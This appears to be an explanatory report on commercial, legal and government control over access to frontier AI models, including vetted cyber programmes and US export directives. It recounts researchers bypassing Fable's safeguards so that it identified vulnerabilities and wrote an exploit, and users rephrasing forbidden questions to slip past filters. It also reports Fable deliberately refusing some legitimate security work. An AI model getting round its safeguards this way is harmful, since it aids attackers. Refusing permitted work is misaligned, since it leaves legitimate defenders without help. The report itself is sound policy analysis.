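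*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by market analysts at IDC, describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a "competitive instrument" and strengthening Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI could have had this commercial motive as well. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API accounts, at standard prices. OpenAI's output would still have passed through a SpaceX product, but OpenAI would have had a direct contract with each developer and a separate account to monitor.

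OpenAI extended the November deadline for cutting Cursor off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept Cursor's access in place. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal will also extend Astra to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections on how its models and their outputs could be used, which fits the reason it gave in August. But its announcement described these protections only in general terms, so Cursor's users cannot tell what SpaceX conceded or what would trigger another cancellation.

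### Cloud companies as suppliers, sellers and shareholders

Many businesses get a model from a cloud company rather than from its developer. For example, Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service. Amazon also makes competing models, and it is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power and one of its largest investors. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at $74.2 billion on paper.

More details of these relationships became public in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. An amended filing shows that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's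 on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to sell widely, and it loses money when it turns a customer away.

The filing also included many of the contracts. They let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and they cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the chip prices, among other things. American securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that is not material, meaning it would not matter to a reasonable investor. Customers may care about different passages, such as any that show whether an investor can influence the supply of Claude.

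### Microsoft, OpenAI and the "AGI" clause

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how a private contract can determine access to future models. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI later said that its non-profit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft, its largest investor, access to OpenAI's most powerful model by declaring that the model was AGI.

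This gave the two companies opposite interests in an imprecise definition. A more measurable one had emerged by late 2024. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report by The Information that an undisclosed 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something different. A very good advertising system might pass the test, and there might never be evidence that a system with great general ability could pass it if OpenAI chose not to sell that system.

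The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025, as OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit business. According to Microsoft (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

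With the panel, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. But the announcement did not say who would appoint the panel's members, what test they would apply or what the safety guardrails were. Much depended on the verdict, because Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue both lasted only until AGI. Until then, companies that wanted OpenAI's models through a cloud company's API generally had to use Azure, with an exception for US national security customers.

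In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft says they are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

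They are probably right about the payments and the exclusive licence. But the April announcement does not mention the rights to research methods, which were due to expire when the panel gave its verdict, if that happened before 2030. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the panel still has that role.

The public knows most about the oldest version of the contract. The 36-page 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of an item in The Verge. The agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The 2023 definition was leaked, and the companies presented the 2025 and 2026 changes in blog posts. When Microsoft reported the October 2025 changes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it attached the blog post as an exhibit. Litigation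 can reveal more of the terms, but only those the parties find useful to their case. GeekWire described one set of exhibits about the two companies as a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his claims.

### What competition law can do

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it refuses one because the two compete. A monopolist has slightly less freedom. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen. The owner had ended a profitable joint ticket with the fourth area and would not sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The court has since said that case was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers California said a claimant must show that the company ended a voluntary and profitable relationship,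 that it still sells the product to similar customers, and that its only conceivable reason for ending the relationship was to sacrifice short-term gains to exclude competition.

Cursor could have met part of this test, because OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years and was still selling the same models to others. But OpenAI had given a reason other than exclusion. Cursor would also have had to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power, which would have been difficult because Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Beam AI, a software vendor, estimated that the cut-off would affect only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Windsurf would have faced the same difficulties with Anthropic, which had cited a shortage of capacity and was competing with several other suppliers.

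European law favours the customer somewhat more, although it too applies only to dominant companies. The traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal to supply is abusive if the product is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the customer and there is no objective justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed this test for platforms that a company has built for outsiders to use. Refusing to make such a platform work with another company's app can be abusive even if the app could survive without it, although security can justify the refusal. A model that a developer offers to anyone through an API arguably resembles such a platform. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider but does not oblige a provider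 to keep a customer.

Competition authorities can also examine the agreements between developers and their investors. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The US Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to obtain information about the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lacked. The staff could read terms that the developers' customers could not, but had to leave much of the detail out of the report.

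Competition cases often take years, which is a further problem for a company that has lost its supply. Windsurf had less than five days' notice. A court can order a supplier to continue while a case is pending, and hiQ won such an order against LinkedIn in 2017. To get it, hiQ had to persuade the judge that its case raised serious questions and that it would probably go out of business without LinkedIn's data. A company that can switch to another AI model would find it hard to show that it faces the same risk.

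## Developers' programmes for vetted users of restricted models

A company that loses access to an ordinary AI model can usually buy a similar one elsewhere. It has less choice if it needs a model that can break into computers or do advanced biology, because Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the full abilities of such models for vetted users.

Developers vet users because a defender and a criminal can make the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When asked for an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), the default GPT-5.5 flagged the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit. It would not try the exploit on a live server, but another version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a tool to do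 so and tested it on a practice system. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the main difference for users was which requests it would accept.

### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and only approved users can use it. When Fable 5 was released in June 2026, Anthropic sent blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which it said happened in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now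 cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)).

For most other work, the two versions are nearly interchangeable. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the version released in November 2026, lists scores of 75.3 per cent for Mythos and 74.6 per cent for Fable on a test of scientific research. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards took effect. The safeguards therefore most disadvantage security and biology specialists, including those with good reasons for their requests.

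Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests fixes. They cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk. A list of unpatched flaws is still useful to an attacker, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the scans to code the customer owns.

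### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first used this kind of restriction on a large scale in Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon (through its cloud division), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name in the announcement.

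Most of these organisations did not gain access through an open application. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said that access was limited to an initial list of organisations, which Amazon's account teams would contact. Amazon and Anthropic gave priority to companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers whose products affected hundreds of millions of people. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic scheme.

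Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5, which replaced the preview in June, cost $10 and $50, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third of the original price.

Before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash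 of the details, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it can later prove it knew them without having revealed them to attackers.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

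This test is reasonable if the aim is to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it favours large organisations by design. A regional hospital might be badly harmed by an attack and still be far too small to qualify. Anthropic did not publish its estimates for individual partners or explain how it chose among organisations that would have passed.

By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, telling the right people and distributing fixes. Three security organisations had warned in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of the project's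 effect on safety compared with how many were fixed and how quickly.

A signed agreement also did not guarantee continued access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that, days after launching Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended it for everyone in response to a US government directive. Anthropic later restored access, initially for a set of American organisations.

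### How to apply for Mythos

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for Mythos through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest of three tiers without needing new approval for current models. The programme has included Mythos 5.2 since the model's release on 9 November.

Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, explains how to apply. An organisation's administrator applies online and gives its legal name, address and registration number, while an individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Both describe their security work and how they would use Claude. They also state that they have certain security measures in place. For the lowest tier, Defense Access, these include a second step at login and replacing, every seven days, the keys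 that software uses to reach Claude. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow such long-lived keys in this tier, and users will need a login method that resists phishing.

Red Team Access is for people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Here Anthropic also wants background checks on staff and evidence of the organisation's work. A testing firm can be considered if it has a recognised accreditation or one recent credit for discovering a published flaw. Otherwise, it must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

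Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. By default, approved users can work only on their own organisation's code and systems. A company that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients must apply again for each service and accept a further contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

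Approved users still face restrictions. In September 2026 a recipient at Fintable published Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which predates the three tiers. Anthropic had stopped blocking basic security testing by default for one named account, but only for the uses the applicant had described. It still blocked ransomware development, large-scale data theft and systems for controlling hacked machines. It would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the permission if activity went beyond the approved uses. The email gave the user a form for reporting legitimate requests that Anthropic had blocked by mistake.

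Under the current programme, Anthropic can, at its "sole discretion", narrow or withdraw a user's access whenever it sees a breach of its policies. Its public contract terms leave the length of notice, "if any", to each programme's rules. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but the help page mentions no appeal. A security team that loses access during an investigation may have to rely on its account manager.

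### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber. By May 2026 it had three levels: the default GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations protecting critical infrastructure. That month OpenAI extended the programme to European organisations, according to UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* (2026).

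In August OpenAI reorganised its programme for vetted users into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue suits most defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining of frequent refusals from the leading models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Main limit |
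|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Defensive work only |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical infrastructure | 25 users, reviewed with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Newest models normally keep standard safeguards |
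| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security testing, vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

An independent researcher may get more from Anthropic, which includes Mythos 5.2 even in its lowest tier. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable general model, unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red. The tiers are hard to compare exactly because neither company publishes the detailed rules for its filters.

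OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives OpenAI wide discretion. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for customers, although a separate OpenAI partner programme allows approved security companies to build such products.

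Even after approval, the ordinary safeguards apply until an administrator enables the reduced ones for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then switch them on as well. This limits the damage from a stolen password or a careless employee, since most of the organisation's requests still go through the ordinary filters.

Individuals must also protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device that a remote attacker cannot copy. OpenAI says that if an individual fails the identity check, its support staff cannot overturn the decision or reveal details of the checks behind it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and asked the users to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

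### Access for biologists

Anthropic's programme for biology is newer. When it expanded its support for scientists in 2026, Anthropic said Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists would have to use the less capable Opus models for the time being. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants.

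By November, researchers could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. It is separate from the cybersecurity programme, so a hospital approved to test its network with Mythos does not automatically get help with drug development. This separation makes sense, because skill in defending computers is no evidence that someone can handle dangerous biological information safely. But a laboratory that needs both kinds of help has to go through two reviews. Anthropic has published much less about who qualifies for the biology programme than about its three cybersecurity tiers.

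### Thirty days of prompts

By vetting a user, a developer learns who they are but not what they will do later. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default, including those of business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Under its public contract terms, this rule overrides such arrangements.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. A user might send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each might look harmless on its own. Automated systems search the stored data for such patterns. A small group of approved staff can read a conversation in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30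 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

Cloud customers face similar conditions. For example, a customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before using Claude under the verification programme on one of Google's cloud services. The addendum allows Google to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days and authorised staff to read them if necessary. Companies that resell these models to certain customers must impose equivalent duties on those customers and give Google the right to enforce the duties directly.

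Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who can see their data, and many found it difficult to use the new models on these terms. Anthropic partly relaxed them less than three months later. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, designed with more than 100 customers, in which the data can stay in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software would look for misuse and alert the customer, whose staff would investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without the 30-day storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that a month earlier OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring for misuse without keeping customers' prompts, so competition may have contributed to the change.

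The new arrangement should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, whom the customer also wants to catch, but less well if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse. The verification programme has a similar weakness. Organisations already exempt from the storage rule can keep the exemption when they use the programme's models on their own systems, so some users with reduced safeguards also leave the shortest record. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to them, but the company loses much of its ability to spot patterns that develop over days.

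### What partners could reveal

Anthropic presented Glasswing as a project whose lessons would benefit the whole industry. However, its agreements initially required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026).

US Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to reconsider its non-disclosure agreements, Becker's Hospital Review reported. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* quotes his argument that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Smaller banks outside the project depended on members such as JPMorganChase to tell them about flaws in software they all used.

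In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they followed the usual norms for responsible disclosure of flaws. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that there had ever been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. In *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, Reuters, 2026), the spokesperson said that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets, and that Anthropic had built it into their contracts.

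Both accounts can be true. A confidentiality clause in a broader contract binds a partner as firmly as a separate agreement, whoever asked for it. It is reasonable to keep an unpatched flaw secret for a while, since publishing it helps attackers before users can protect themselves. But that does not justify preventing a bank from privately warning another bank or the maintainer who could fix the flaw. The revised policy permits such warnings but does not require them. Neither company tells approved users on its programme page to report flaws to the software's maker, although it may do so in the terms shown to applicants.

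Much more about these programmes is public than it was in April, including the main eligibility rules, security requirements and storage periods. Applicants to Anthropic's programme see its full terms before accepting them and can download a copy, but the help page does not reproduce them. The original Glasswing contracts remain unpublished, as do a full list of members and figures for how many applicants each company rejects or removes.

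### Access without permission

A vetting programme can fail even if every approved partner is trustworthy. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group gained access partly because one member worked for a third-party contractor (Fortune, 2026). Its members apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, according to The Next Web.

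The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread further, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

No known harm resulted, but the incident undermines the claim that restricted access makes every user traceable. Outsiders can get in through a contractor's system without ever applying. The programme's current requirements address part of this problem. For example, organisations in the higher tiers must use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network connections. But these rules apply to customers, so Anthropic has to control its own suppliers separately.

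### Who benefits from restriction

The main argument for restricting these models is that it gives defenders time. They need it because they have to fix as many flaws as possible and then persuade users to install the updates, while an attacker needs to find only one useful flaw. But the head start was short. In June Anthropic expected that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI's Astra reached what the company called critical hacking abilities in tests, and OpenAI delayed its release.

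Vetting also makes misuse easier to trace. The security practitioner Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the rules that make banks verify their customers. A criminal who has to attach a real identity to an account takes a greater risk than one who can open it anonymously. American legislation requires banks to check their customers, whereas AI developers largely design their own checks.

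Critics worry about the power that selective access gives developers. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Several launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. If Mythos improves those products, competitors without access could lose customers. Axios also pointed out that developers can earn money this way from models they consider too dangerous for general release.

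Anthropic has responded that it wants to widen access as quickly as its safeguards allow. It has since opened applications, cut prices and begun putting Mythos into other companies' security tools. These steps address some of the criticism, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide who qualifies. In April Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this work.

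Anthropic's published criteria have become less informative in one respect. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment in which it operated, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The version that covers Mythos 5.2 omits this list and concentrates on the evidence applicants should provide. An organisation turned down because of its country's laws might therefore not know the reason and waste time gathering more certificates.

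Volunteers in small open-source projects maintain much of the software that large companies use, and a sudden increase in reported flaws gives them more work. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced a further $35 million in Claude credits in August. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its security tools. Individual maintainers can apply for the lowest tier of each company's programme. Credits can help a maintainer write a patch, but they do not pay for the hours spent checking it and making sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic's April cash donations were small beside the $100 million in credits it offered Glasswing participants.

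Foreign institutions depend on decisions made in the United States. All 11 outside launch partners were American, although the June expansion reached more than 15 countries. When Mythos 5 came out, it was unclear whether Australian organisations would get it, and iTnews said in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* that it had asked Anthropic. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible at home and abroad. A foreign power company applying for the highest tier, even just to test its own grid, must therefore satisfy a government to which it has no political recourse.

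## US government control of early access

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, US officials were approving early customers for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law giving them that role. Their influence came from an export-control order to Anthropic, a request that OpenAI accepted, and a voluntary review procedure that the government has not published.

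### The terms of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which created the review procedure. An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. This order relies on the president's general authority and names no statute. Much of it concerns the security of government computers. Section 3, on new AI models, gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

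The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order makes it classified. The director of the NSA decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and officials at the White House and the Pentagon. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not what the threshold is.

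Developers who choose to take part in the framework can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will receive it early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Government access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These seem intended mainly to stop officials from leaking a developer's secrets. The order leaves open whether a developer may tell its customers that a review is under way.

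The order places the 30 days before a developer releases its model to "other trusted partners" and sets no date for release to anyone else, though press reports have often described the period as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critical essay published days after the signing, notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners' privileged access may last. In theory, a model could stay with those partners indefinitely. A developer that wants to sell its model widely has good reason to prevent this, and if the procedure is truly voluntary, it could go ahead with a general release. According to reports cited in the essay, officials first planned a 90-day period, and the cut to 30 helped win over sceptical companies.

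Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, repeats the point. The clause only stops agencies from using section 3 as a basis for licensing. Section 5 expressly preserves whatever powers they hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue an agency that treated the framework as compulsory.

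### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

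Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Other companies learn of the rule only if somebody discloses it. Anthropic announced the directive the same day, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

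Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it responded to a rule about foreigners by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. One business account may serve employees of many nationalities, and an app built on Claude may have users Anthropic has never dealt with. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but not their nationality.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude and owns a large stake in Anthropic. The researchers had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. NSA reviewers had also raised concerns, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

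Anthropic disputed that the finding justified withdrawing a product. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such "jailbreaks", and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and Commerce's letter offered no technical case to compare with Anthropic's.

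Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. This order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

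By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. It did not say whether any of this was a condition of lifting the controls.

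Officials' descriptions of the episode differ from the language of the June order. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that no such review was required. The executive order, signed ten days before the directive, requires the NSA to consult several other offices before it designates a model.

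The government also kept a role in access after Commerce stopped requiring licences. When Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which was not yet public, to a small set of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

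OpenAI agreed. It had planned an open launch on 26 June, but that day it opened a preview to around 20 organisations instead, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said publicly that it had started with a small group at the government's request and had told officials which organisations were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on a report by The Information, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The executive order describes developers and officials choosing partners together, whereas the arrangement Altman described gave officials a veto over each one. TechSpot said it was unclear what criteria officials were using.

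The delay was reportedly meant to let American intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media, but the company presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). The company described the preview as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

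On 8 July, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cited an Axios report that the White House had cleared the general launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI had scheduled the launch for the next day, so the preview lasted about two weeks. The benchmark and the framework were not due until August, so officials were already deciding on releases before they had finished the procedure for making those decisions.

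### A framework few people have read

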